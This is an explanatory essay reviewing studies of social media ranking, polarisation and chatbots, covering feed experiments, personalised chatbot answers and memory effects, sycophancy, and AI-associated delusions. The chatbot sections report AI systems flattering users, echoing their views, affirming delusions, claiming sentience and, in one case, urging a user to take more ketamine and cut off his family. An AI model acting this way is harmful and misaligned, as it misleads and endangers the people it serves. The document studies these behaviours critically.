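Two large experiments run with Facebook's owner, Meta, during the 2020 US presidential election found almost no effect on people's politics. Nyhan and colleagues ranked posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a random half of 23,377 Facebook users for three months. Those sources then made up 36.2% of these users' feeds, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the freed space than opposing sources did. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of attitude and belief, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard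 deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). The users whose feeds were changed also became more likely to click on or like the like-minded posts they still saw.

The other experiment moved users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) again found no detectable change in political attitudes. They report that users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, pointed out in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* (2023) that social media is just one of many influences on people.

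Both experiments changed feeds without regard to what the posts said. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead chose which posts to target by their content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 under a different title. They had a language model check political posts on X for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and flagged any post that showed at least four. A browser extension then re-ranked volunteers' feeds in the summer of 2024. The 1,256 people who finished the study spent three days on their normal feed and seven on the version the researchers assigned them.

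In one trial, participants saw 91% fewer flagged posts than a control group and afterwards rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel trial, participants saw 23% more flagged posts and rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The researchers also recruited only people whose feeds contained plenty of politics. But the two trials moved people in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts cause hostility. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

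A larger and longer test found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Its 9,386 participants had either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative added posts from 95 credible news sources, and another ranked posts higher for qualities such as compassion and reasoning and lower for insults and outrage. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. Only the two alternatives described above had a statistically significant effect individually.

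None of the five algorithms improved people's knowledge of the news, including the one that filled up to 15% of the feed with news. These results suggest that a feed can reduce hostility a little without people learning more of the same facts.

### Why turning the algorithm off may not undo its effects

A study by Gauthier and colleagues may explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on political views. Besides recording feeds, the researchers paid 4,965 X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, than those who stayed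 on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or their dislike of the other party.

The accounts people follow seem to explain this. Those who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of those who had never switched. When people turn the algorithm off, they keep the accounts they found through it. This also makes ranking harder to separate from choice, since an algorithm's suggestions today change what a chronological feed contains next month.

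The participants who began on the chronological feed, only 24% of the total, had chosen it over the default, so they may react differently from other users. The shift in a conservative direction may also be specific to X in 2023. Most of the shift was among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The sample was too small to establish that difference reliably, but if it is real, the algorithm widened the gap between the parties by shifting Republicans' views.

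Short experiments have other limits. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that changing a feed for three months cannot show the effects of years of using the old one, and that adding agreeable content might do more harm than removing it does good. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on their phones. They also expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently, and users who became less hostile would share less hostile posts.

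In the model of Marta's street, changing everyone's feed can have a much larger effect than changing one person's. Suppose Marta gives a tenth of her attention to her feed and the rest to her neighbours. If only her feed shifts by 10 points, her opinion shifts by 1 point. If the feeds of everyone on her side of the street shift by 10 points, the neighbours she listens to move too, and with little contact across the road (*e* = 0.01) her side eventually moves by about 9 points. An experiment that changed the feeds of scattered individuals would detect only the 1-point shift. The numbers are invented, and real people also have sources that no platform controls, but the example shows why a small effect in a field experiment doesn't guarantee a small effect on society.

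### Partisan clusters on a simulated platform

Researchers cannot rebuild a real platform, so some have built artificial ones. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 users, each played by a language model with a personality based on a respondent to a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

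The simulated users mostly followed others in their own party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, which is the number of ties between groups minus the number within groups, divided by the total. The index runs from −1, when all ties are within groups, to 1, when all ties are between groups. The simulated platform averaged −0.84, so about 92% of ties were within a group.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such clusters can form without any recommendation algorithm. Their basic platform is weak evidence for this, because half of each user's timeline consisted of popular posts by strangers, which is a simple form of ranking. The version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a better test. It spread followers much more evenly among users but did not reduce the partisan clustering. Showing users more posts from the other party also had little effect, since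 they kept engaging with their own side. The most successful of six changes favoured posts showing empathy and reasoning, but it only brought the index to −0.74, or 87% of ties within a group.

Larooij and Törnberg trace the clustering to reposts. Users repost what they react to strongly, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and these accounts shape what they see and react to next. But the users are simulated, and a language model told to play a committed Republican might follow other Republicans more faithfully than a real one would. Larooij and Törnberg also warn of built-in biases and say such simulations are difficult to check against reality. The results show that partisan clusters could arise without ranking, but they don't reliably show how much of the real clustering arose that way. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*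 (2026) uses simulated users more modestly, to compare possible changes to a feed cheaply before anyone tests them on people.

### How much of the split comes from ranking

Ranking appears to be a minor direct cause of the political split in what people see. On X in 2023, Democrats' feeds differed from those of Republicans and independents by 47 points without ranking and by 45 points with it. Most of the difference came from the accounts people followed. However, the comparison leaves out any effect the algorithm had on whom people followed. Three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the study and may have found some of those accounts through it, but nobody has measured how many.

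Its measured effects on people's views and feelings are also modest. In the experiments, these effects ranged from undetectable to about a tenth of a standard deviation, or one to three points on a 100-point scale. Almost all of this evidence comes from American politics, and none of it covers a whole society over several years, so the long-run effect could be considerably larger.

Ranking seems more to blame for the loss of common sources. X's algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations by more than half, for reasons unrelated to whether readers needed shared facts. Restoring those posts would help people in a bubble, who don't see them now, but it would do much less for people who have already learned to distrust the organisations that write them. Turning the ranking off would not restore their trust.

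## How chatbots give different people different answers

Each post on a platform has an author and a web address, regardless of how the platform ranks it. Marta can look up the digger rumour that topped Owen's feed and read the replies, and a fact-checker can publish one response for everybody. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, and nobody else sees it unless that person shares it. A neighbour who types the same question may get a different answer.

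Models pick their words partly at random, so even one person who asks the same question twice gets two different answers. Differences that depend on who is asking matter more for desynchronisation, because they can skew that person's answers in the same direction every time.

### How details about the user reach the model

Before each reply, the software around a model combines the developer's standing instructions, anything the product has stored about the user, the conversation so far and the new question into one long text. The model responds to all of it, so a detail about the user anywhere in the text can affect the reply. Users can mention such details in the question or type them into *custom instructions*, a settings box whose contents apply to every conversation. The product can also save *memories*, short notes from earlier chats that it brings into later ones. Even without any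 of these, a user's vocabulary and interests give the model clues to their age, sex, income and education.

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) compared custom instructions with memories in ChatGPT. They invented two American personas with opposite opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines, one typical of Republican voters and the other of Democratic voters. Neither persona named a party. A third, neutral persona had no stored details.

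ChatGPT saved nothing to its memory when the researchers stated the opinions up to ten times. It saved a note on abortion only after eight messages of discussion, and the note was a paragraph in its own words. When the Republican persona sent 20 messages against diversity programmes, ChatGPT responded with counterarguments, and it stored the opinion only when the researchers explicitly told it to remember. A stored profile therefore depends on what the software saves and how it words the note, as well as on what the user said.

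The researchers then asked each version the same eight questions. When they asked for three ways to improve America, the version with Republican opinions in its custom instructions recommended border barriers, term limits for Congress and local school choice. The Democratic version recommended more money for public schools, automatic voter registration and clean energy. None of these topics appeared in the stored opinions. When the opinions were stored as memories instead of instructions, both versions recommended strengthening education, but one did so to have schools teach national history and American values, and the other to improve social mobility. Two people given those answers could agree that education matters without noticing that they meant different things.

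This is a small study of one model, GPT-4o, and each version answered most questions only once, so chance could explain some of the contrasts. The choice of news stories varied from day to day and was unrelated to the persona. Answers about the effects of climate change were similar. On average, 23% of the words in a pair of answers from the two Republican versions appeared in both, compared with 24% or 25% when a Republican version was paired with a Democratic one, so the case for a Republican slant rests on the researchers' reading of the answers.

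### Telling the model who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) ran a much larger test in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, with 30,990 responses from six leading models. They took questions from three political questionnaires and varied only a short preamble, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For the questions from Pew Research Center surveys, they knew how real Democrats and Republicans had answered. The table covers the 500 questions that divided the parties most. Its last column comes from a follow-up on 30 questions, in which they also asked each model which answer the person wanted to hear.

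| Who is asking | Questions on which the model came closer to Democrats (range across models) | Model picks the Democratic option as what the asker wants (average) |
|---|---|---|
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% | 75% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The Republican preamble lowered the share by between 28 and 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On a finer measure of distance, it moved answers about eight times as far as the Democratic preamble did. Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because the models already treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked models to describe that person, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies.

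They add that the models leaning furthest left by default also moved furthest right for a Republican, and argue that a fixed ideology would not produce this pattern. The pattern supports their argument less than it appears to, because there are only six models and the default score enters both sides of the comparison, which tends to produce such a correlation by itself. A model could also interpret the preamble as a request to answer *as* a conservative Republican. But the gap between the answers for the two kinds of partisan is hard to dismiss, since it was at least 42 points in every model.

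Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot by party. A stored memory can do it for them.

### What one remembered sentence does to the sources

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with questions about that year's US midterm elections. Three models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic answered five questions, including whether fraud was likely to help decide the result. For each question, every model's search tool returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory. Just before the question, the software inserted either one of nine memories about the user, usually one sentence long, or nothing. Each combination was repeated ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials.

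The memory with the largest effect was a stated preference, "The user likes to read" followed by a publisher's name. It raised the share of answers with that publisher among the first three citations by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 for right-leaning ones. The OpenAI models cited only about three sources per answer, so the memory often determined whether a reader saw the publisher at all. For one of them, GPT-6 Luna, the right-leaning publisher's share rose from 8% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles anyway, so the memory mostly moved the preferred publisher up the list.

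A memory that the user was a Republican had a smaller effect, equivalent to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. A memory that the user was a Democrat produced no clear change from having no memory. This matches the lopsided pattern that Törnberg and Schimmel found, perhaps for a similar reason, since all six models already favoured left-leaning publishers. Memories that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker, jobs that each lean heavily towards one party, had no significant effect, and neither did a memory that the user kept a houseplant. So the models responded to what a memory stated, with little sign that they inferred a person's politics from their occupation.

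In another memory, similar to the record Owen's assistant keeps of his distrust of utilities, the user did not trust the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election. This memory shifted citations to the right by about as much as the Republican memory, and raised citation of the false or conspiratorial articles by 6.3 points on average. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 24% of answers without the memory and 54% with it. The changes in the other two Claude models were too uncertain to count, and the OpenAI models never cited these articles. For a user like Owen, the choice of assistant could matter more than anything in the profile.

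An answer may cite a false article to rebut it. The memory also mentioned a theory about the election, which made the article more relevant to this user. Hagar used purpose-built software instead of commercial products, whose memories build up over months and may have larger or smaller effects. Still, he concluded from the results that AI agents are closer to personalised social media than to traditional search engines, which earlier audits had found to personalise only a little. He notes that people often don't know how much a product has stored about them and don't edit it.

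### Treating answers as testimony

These experiments measured what models write, but whether those answers change people's beliefs depends on how much weight people give them. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, suggest treating a chatbot's answers as testimony, meaning information about the world that seems to come from a speaker. In their account, how far each answer moves a belief depends on how reliable the speaker appears and how firmly the listener already holds the belief.

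Pollak and colleagues point to warmth, persona and memory as features that may make a chatbot seem more reliable. Personalisation may add to this effect if the chatbot picks arguments that suit the user's outlook. Longer answers can also make a chatbot seem more reliable. In one study that Morrin and colleagues cite, they made people more confident even though the added text was no more accurate.

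Sycophancy is a more direct problem, because it changes what a chatbot says to match what the listener already thinks. It comes partly from preference tuning, since the people who rate answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests in which stating a wrong opinion led models to agree with it 64% of the time on average. In another experiment, people who talked briefly with an agreeable chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views, and they tended to see the chatbot as unbiased.

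A long conversation can turn this into near-certainty. Suppose Owen wonders whether the water company is covering up for its contractor, and starts at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. He raises the idea with his assistant ten times in different words and gets ten replies that support it. He treats each reply as independent evidence, 1.5 times as likely if there is a cover-up as if there isn't. His odds become

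1/4 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14.4,

or about 94%. He passes 50% at the fourth reply, and no single reply seems to do much.

The multiplication is correct, but it may be the wrong sum. The right one depends on where the replies come from.

| Source of the ten replies | Combined likelihood ratio | Owen's belief should be |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent pieces of evidence | 57.7 | 94% |
| One piece of evidence, reworded ten times | 1.5 | 27% |
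| Agreement he would have got either way | 1 | 20% |

If an assistant only echoes a user who suspects a cover-up, it would agree whether or not there was one, so its agreement is not evidence and should not change his belief. Relying on it is like checking a headline by buying more copies of the same newspaper, except that the repetition is harder to spot because each answer has new wording and may contain new details.

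### How agreement can split a group

Private echoes can also make people disagree who started out with the same belief. Suppose a hundred people on the street all think there is a 20% chance of a cover-up. Twenty of them happen to voice the suspicion to their chatbots, and eighty say they doubt it. If each chatbot then supplies only examples that fit what its user said, and the users take these for a fair sample, the twenty will grow sure of the cover-up and the eighty will grow sure there was none. The average belief on the street will still be about 20%. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that users who reason correctly, but wrongly assume that the chatbot draws its examples from the world, become more confident in whatever they first suggested but get no closer to the truth on average.

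An experiment tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and then got two more sequences from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1, revising their guess each time. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. When the chatbot presented even numbers from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With the chatbot's default behaviour, only 5.9% did, and confidence in that group rose about as much as in the group whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses.

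Examples that fit a person's guess were enough to produce this effect, even without flattery. Among people whose chatbot was told to praise them, but not which numbers to show, 11.8% found the rule. The puzzle suits the theory, since examples that fit a narrow guess are bound to mislead when the true rule is broader. People in the random-list group were also the most likely to drop out, which may have affected the comparison.

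Telling people about sycophancy may be one remedy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates sycophancy with a user who starts at even odds on a claim, updates perfectly, and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, the user voices an opinion and the chatbot reports one of two facts. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, making it up if necessary. As in Owen's case, the user treats each report as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for or against the claim.

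An impartial chatbot almost never led the user to 99% confidence in the false answer. One that was sycophantic in every round did so in half of the simulated conversations, and being sycophantic in just a tenth of rounds was enough to raise the rate. The researchers then tried two remedies:

- **Only true facts.** They stopped the chatbot from making things up. Fewer users went wrong, but some still did, because the chatbot could choose which truths to report.
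- **A warned user.** They had the user allow for sycophancy and estimate how much of it there was. This also helped. The remaining danger was greatest at middling levels, since a chatbot that always agrees soon gives itself away.

Even with both remedies together, sycophancy raised the rate of false certainty. A chatbot that selected true facts misled a warned user more than one that made facts up did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

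The simulated user has no other source of information, which in the street model means giving all their attention to a private source. A real user can ask a neighbour, and one independent answer might undo the effect of many echoes. But the simulation shows that a person can go wrong in this way without being gullible or careless.

### Delusions that form in conversation

A small number of chatbot users have changed their beliefs drastically. One, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis, became convinced while using ChatGPT that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself that she could unlock. Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) quotes a reply from her chat logs: "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something." Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, treated her, and Longreads (2026) describes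 hers as the first case of AI-associated psychosis in a peer-reviewed journal.

Chandra and colleagues retell the story of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He eventually suspected that it was flattering him, but this did not stop his delusions from worsening.

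The press calls such cases "AI psychosis". Morrin and colleagues prefer *AI-associated delusions*, because hallucinations and disordered thinking have been uncommon in the reports so far. They also point out that extreme beliefs in human groups, such as sects, have the backing of other people, whereas a chatbot's validation often reflects only what the user already believes. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) describes what is missing as "epistemic friction", the resistance other people usually offer when someone's account of the world stops making sense to them.

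The philosopher Lucy Osler gives the fullest account of how a person and a chatbot can develop a delusion together. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) argues that people can hallucinate *with* a chatbot, in addition to the more commonly described case of it hallucinating *at* them. She starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across a person and their tools, as when someone relies on a diary to remember. A chatbot can fill the diary's role, but it also responds to what the user writes and adds to it, so it can affirm a delusion that a diary would only record.

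Two changes to ChatGPT in April 2025 look like an accidental test of these ideas. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and later acknowledged that the update had made it excessively sycophantic. ChatGPT also gained memory across separate chats. Pollak and colleagues report that some members of online communities built around spiritual conversations with chatbots date their awakening to this period. Nobody has yet established whether the number of cases rose. Because both changes came in the same month, a rise alone would not show which one was responsible.

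Sycophancy has also been hard to remove. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic, but after users complained, the company promised to make it "warmer and friendlier". Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports Osler's view that companies have a financial reason to keep users engaged, and therefore to keep chatbots agreeable.

### What the chat logs contain

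*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the complete chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. The histories contain 391,562 messages, mostly from exchanges with GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 28 descriptions of things a user or chatbot might do and had a language model check every message against them. The model's answers matched the majority judgment of human readers 78% of the time.

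The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Signs of delusion appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

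Moore and colleagues also report that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, but they count summarising what the user has just written as sycophancy, and ordinary helpful answers do that too. The study had no comparison group of heavy chatbot users who came to no harm. The logs show how these conversations went and that the chatbots took an active part, but they cannot establish how unusual such behaviour is or whether the same users would have become ill without it.

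### What case reports cannot show

The published figures cover only cases that somebody noticed. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 collected by the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Moore and colleagues cite a search of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) analyses 35 reported cases. These sets may overlap, and journalists and support groups tend to hear about the most dramatic cases.

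None of these counts gives a rate. Suppose one adult in 5,000 develops a psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI. If a chatbot had a billion adult users, 200,000 of them would do so each year, and many would talk to it about their delusions. Three hundred known cases are therefore compatible with chatbots causing no delusions, but also with chatbots causing many thousands that nobody has recorded. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need to follow large groups of people with different patterns of use and compare how many in each group develop psychosis.

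The order of events is often unclear too. Some people may turn to a chatbot at all hours because they are already becoming ill and want reassurance. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that people with psychosis have long built books, films and new technologies into their delusions. A chatbot might start a delusion, strengthen an existing one, help develop it or merely be its subject, and a case history may not reveal which. Morrin and colleagues, who have studied these cases closely, think that in most of them the chatbot contributed but was not the sole cause. They presume that such cases are infrequent, but call this provisional because no epidemiological studies exist.

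Laboratory tests only partly fill the gap. Many consist of a single worrying message, and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises this approach because it misses deterioration that builds up over a long exchange. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that researchers almost never test the apps people use, and instead access the models through the interface for programmers. Better tests would show how often chatbots encourage delusions, but they still would not show how often people develop them.

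Pollak and colleagues regard the clinical cases as the visible extreme of a much wider range, in which many healthy users' beliefs shift a little and become less tied to common standards of evidence. The short experiments on agreeable chatbots make these small shifts plausible. Nobody has measured whether they last or add up over years of private conversation.

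## The case that chatbots bring people's beliefs closer together

Several writers argued in early 2026 that even if an agreeable chatbot moves two people's beliefs apart, it can still leave them closer than the feeds and forums it replaces would have. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides communication technologies into diverging ones, which give people more varied accounts of the world than they had before, and converging ones, which make those accounts more alike. He counts the printing press and social media as diverging. His main example of a converging technology is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three evening newscasts. He expects chatbots to make people's accounts of the world more alike, as television did.

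The philosopher Dan Williams called chatbots "a technocratising force" in an essay that Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes at length. He meant that they return influence from the crowd to experts. The *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch then published data in support. Their argument has four premises:

1. A few models serve almost everyone.
2. Those models learn from overlapping sources, so they give similar answers.
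3. Their makers profit from accuracy.
4. Users accept correction from them.

If all four hold, the two sides of Marta's street have the same private source. In the street model, *a* then equals *b* and the lasting gap falls to zero, however little the two sides talk. With a tenth of everyone's attention on the shared source and *e* at 0.01, the gap halves in under six rounds, compared with 34 when the neighbours have only each other. The lasting gap would also shrink if the chatbots still differed a little. If they told one side there was a 60% chance that a digger hit the pipe and told the other 40%, instead of 80% and 20%, it would drop from 51 points to 17.

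### How many people use the same few models

Chatbot use is concentrated. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites company figures of 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and more than a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini. It also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 42% of American adults said they used chatbots to search for information. Others read AI answers without opening a chatbot, because search engines show them above the results. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* reports Pew's finding from March 2025 that people were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared.

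Searching for information differs from following politics, though. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) includes a survey of 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 election. Only 9% had used a chatbot for political information in the previous four weeks, while 54% had used television. The chatbot figure has probably risen since.

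The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. People who give up a partisan feed for a chatbot will probably end up with beliefs closer to their neighbours', but those who give up the evening news that their neighbours also watch may end up with beliefs further from theirs, even if the chatbot is accurate.

### How similar the answers are

Matthews began with a killing in Minneapolis, where an immigration agent shot a driver, Renee Good. Users on X asked Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the thread. According to Matthews, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers. The Argument attributes such agreement to shared training text, where major newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share than they do of the internet, and to a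 few thousand researchers who move between the same companies.

A much larger sample shows less agreement. Noah Smith, in an essay republished by Asia Times, quotes a study by Renault and colleagues, which covered almost 1.7 million fact-checking requests that X users made to the AI services Grok and Perplexity in 2025. When both had rated a post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a claim true and the other false. Some of the disagreement comes from hard cases, since human fact-checkers agreed with each other on only 64% of ratings in a smaller sample.

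Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* compared the chatbots with tens of thousands of survey responses on political opinions. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the source of the responses as the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. All four steered people away from both extremes, and they almost never agreed with claims that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism. Burn-Murdoch reports that the chatbots still steered people away from the extremes when they had information about a user's politics.

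That can be true even if models give very different answers to Democrats and Republicans, as Törnberg and Schimmel found. Suppose two users' views are at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale, and their chatbots give answers at 35 and 65. Each answer is on the user's side of the midpoint but still pulls the user towards the middle.

The blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (From Arse to Elbow, 2026) objects that Burn-Murdoch used data designed to accentuate differences between the parties, so the position he treated as far left was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, the chatbots were moderating some views that few people would call extreme. The post also criticises him for treating the centre as "objective reality", when expert opinion can be wrong and fringe opinion right. As Kotran notes, the analysis was a simulation, so it can show which way chatbots push but not how far real people move.

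### Whether accuracy pays

Williams expects commercial pressure to keep chatbots accurate. Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media* summarises his essay as arguing that AI companies compete on intelligence and accuracy, whereas social media companies compete for attention. Kotran adds that AI companies' most important customers are businesses, and that lawyers and bankers have no use for a model that gets facts wrong.

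This argument is convincing when the customer is a law firm, but less so when the customer is someone who wants company late at night and may prefer agreement. Both may use the same model, so the accuracy the law firm pays for can also benefit the person seeking company, but the developer can still make its consumer product more agreeable. OpenAI promised to do roughly that when users complained about GPT-5.

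Matthews's biggest doubt is about sycophancy. He suspects that it becomes serious only for a minority of users who have given a model a great deal of context, and he hopes that the cost of lawsuits will push companies to reduce it. Memory weakens the case that only a minority is affected, because it gives the model context about the user before a conversation starts. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Context about the user often made models more agreeable, and a condensed memory profile had the largest effect for three of the five models tested. One model showed no significant change.

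An owner may also want something other than accuracy. In 2025, xAI instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company reversed many of the changes. The Argument takes this as a sign that training text makes it hard for owners to impose their politics on a model. But this was one clumsy attempt, and Burn-Murdoch's results put Grok to the right of its rivals, so an owner may be able to shift a model's politics somewhat without ruining it.

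### What happens when a chatbot contradicts a believer

The best evidence that people accept correction comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that talking to a chatbot weakened such beliefs far more than earlier corrections had. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they repeated the test on 2,193 American adults and tried to find out why it worked.

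Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model summarised each belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a chatbot that argued against the belief and rated the statement again. Other groups followed altered versions of this procedure.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
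| **First experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
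| Dialogue on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Williams attributes part of the effect to chatbots' manners, since they can correct people without the condescension of a human expert. The experiments provide little support for this explanation, and Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do about as well as chatbots if they could supply comparable evidence. However, the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, and the chatbot may have been just as polite to the group expecting a debate as to the others.

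Distrust of AI reduced the effect without removing it. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that, among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, the chatbot still lowered belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. The chatbot also lowered belief among people whose friends and family shared the theory. But everyone in these experiments read the chatbot's replies. Someone who distrusts all chatbots may never ask one, and people who had already found the counterarguments weak changed their minds less. That describes Owen fairly well if his forum has prepared him for the company's account.

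Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the standard dialogues, average confidence in the theory fell from about 80 to between 66 and 70. Of those who began above the midpoint, 17% ended below it in the first experiment and 23% in the second. The researchers took these ratings straight after the conversation. They had also instructed the chatbot to challenge the belief, which an ordinary assistant may not do unless its user asks.

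### Whether opinions move together

A chatbot can change many people's beliefs without bringing those beliefs closer together. Suppose Democrats average 7 out of 10 in support for a policy and Republicans average 4. If a conversation raises everyone's support by half a point, the gap is still 3. The gap narrows only if the conversation moves the two groups by different amounts or in opposite directions.

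In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested this directly by having 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading models. Three quarters were assigned a policy topic, such as taxes, climate or how chatbots should behave, and the rest talked about travel. The policy topics had all come up in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. The researchers could therefore compare how chatbots changed people's opinions with how deliberation among citizens had changed them.

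The average shifts in opinion were positively correlated with those in the polls, and the six models had similar influence. But deliberation had narrowed the gap between the parties by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while with the chatbots it grew by 0.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. The overall spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 with the chatbots, whereas it fell by 0.13 after deliberation. The difference between the chatbot and travel groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

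Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation, but they did not test it. The conversations also lasted only ten minutes on average. Even so, the study tested real people for the effect that Burn-Murdoch found in simulation, and the effect did not appear.

The conspiracy experiments may have gone differently because the evidence on many of those theories is one-sided and the chatbot had instructions to present the evidence against them. Chatbots may bring people's beliefs closer together on such questions but leave people as divided as before on tax.

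How people feel about the other party is a separate question from what they believe. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) tested whether discussing a political issue with an AI partner would make people favour their own party less, and found no overall benefit compared with a task without AI. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) concludes that AI help with political posts can soften hostility while pushing positions further apart. It attributes this partly to models affirming what users already think in discussions mostly among people on the same side.

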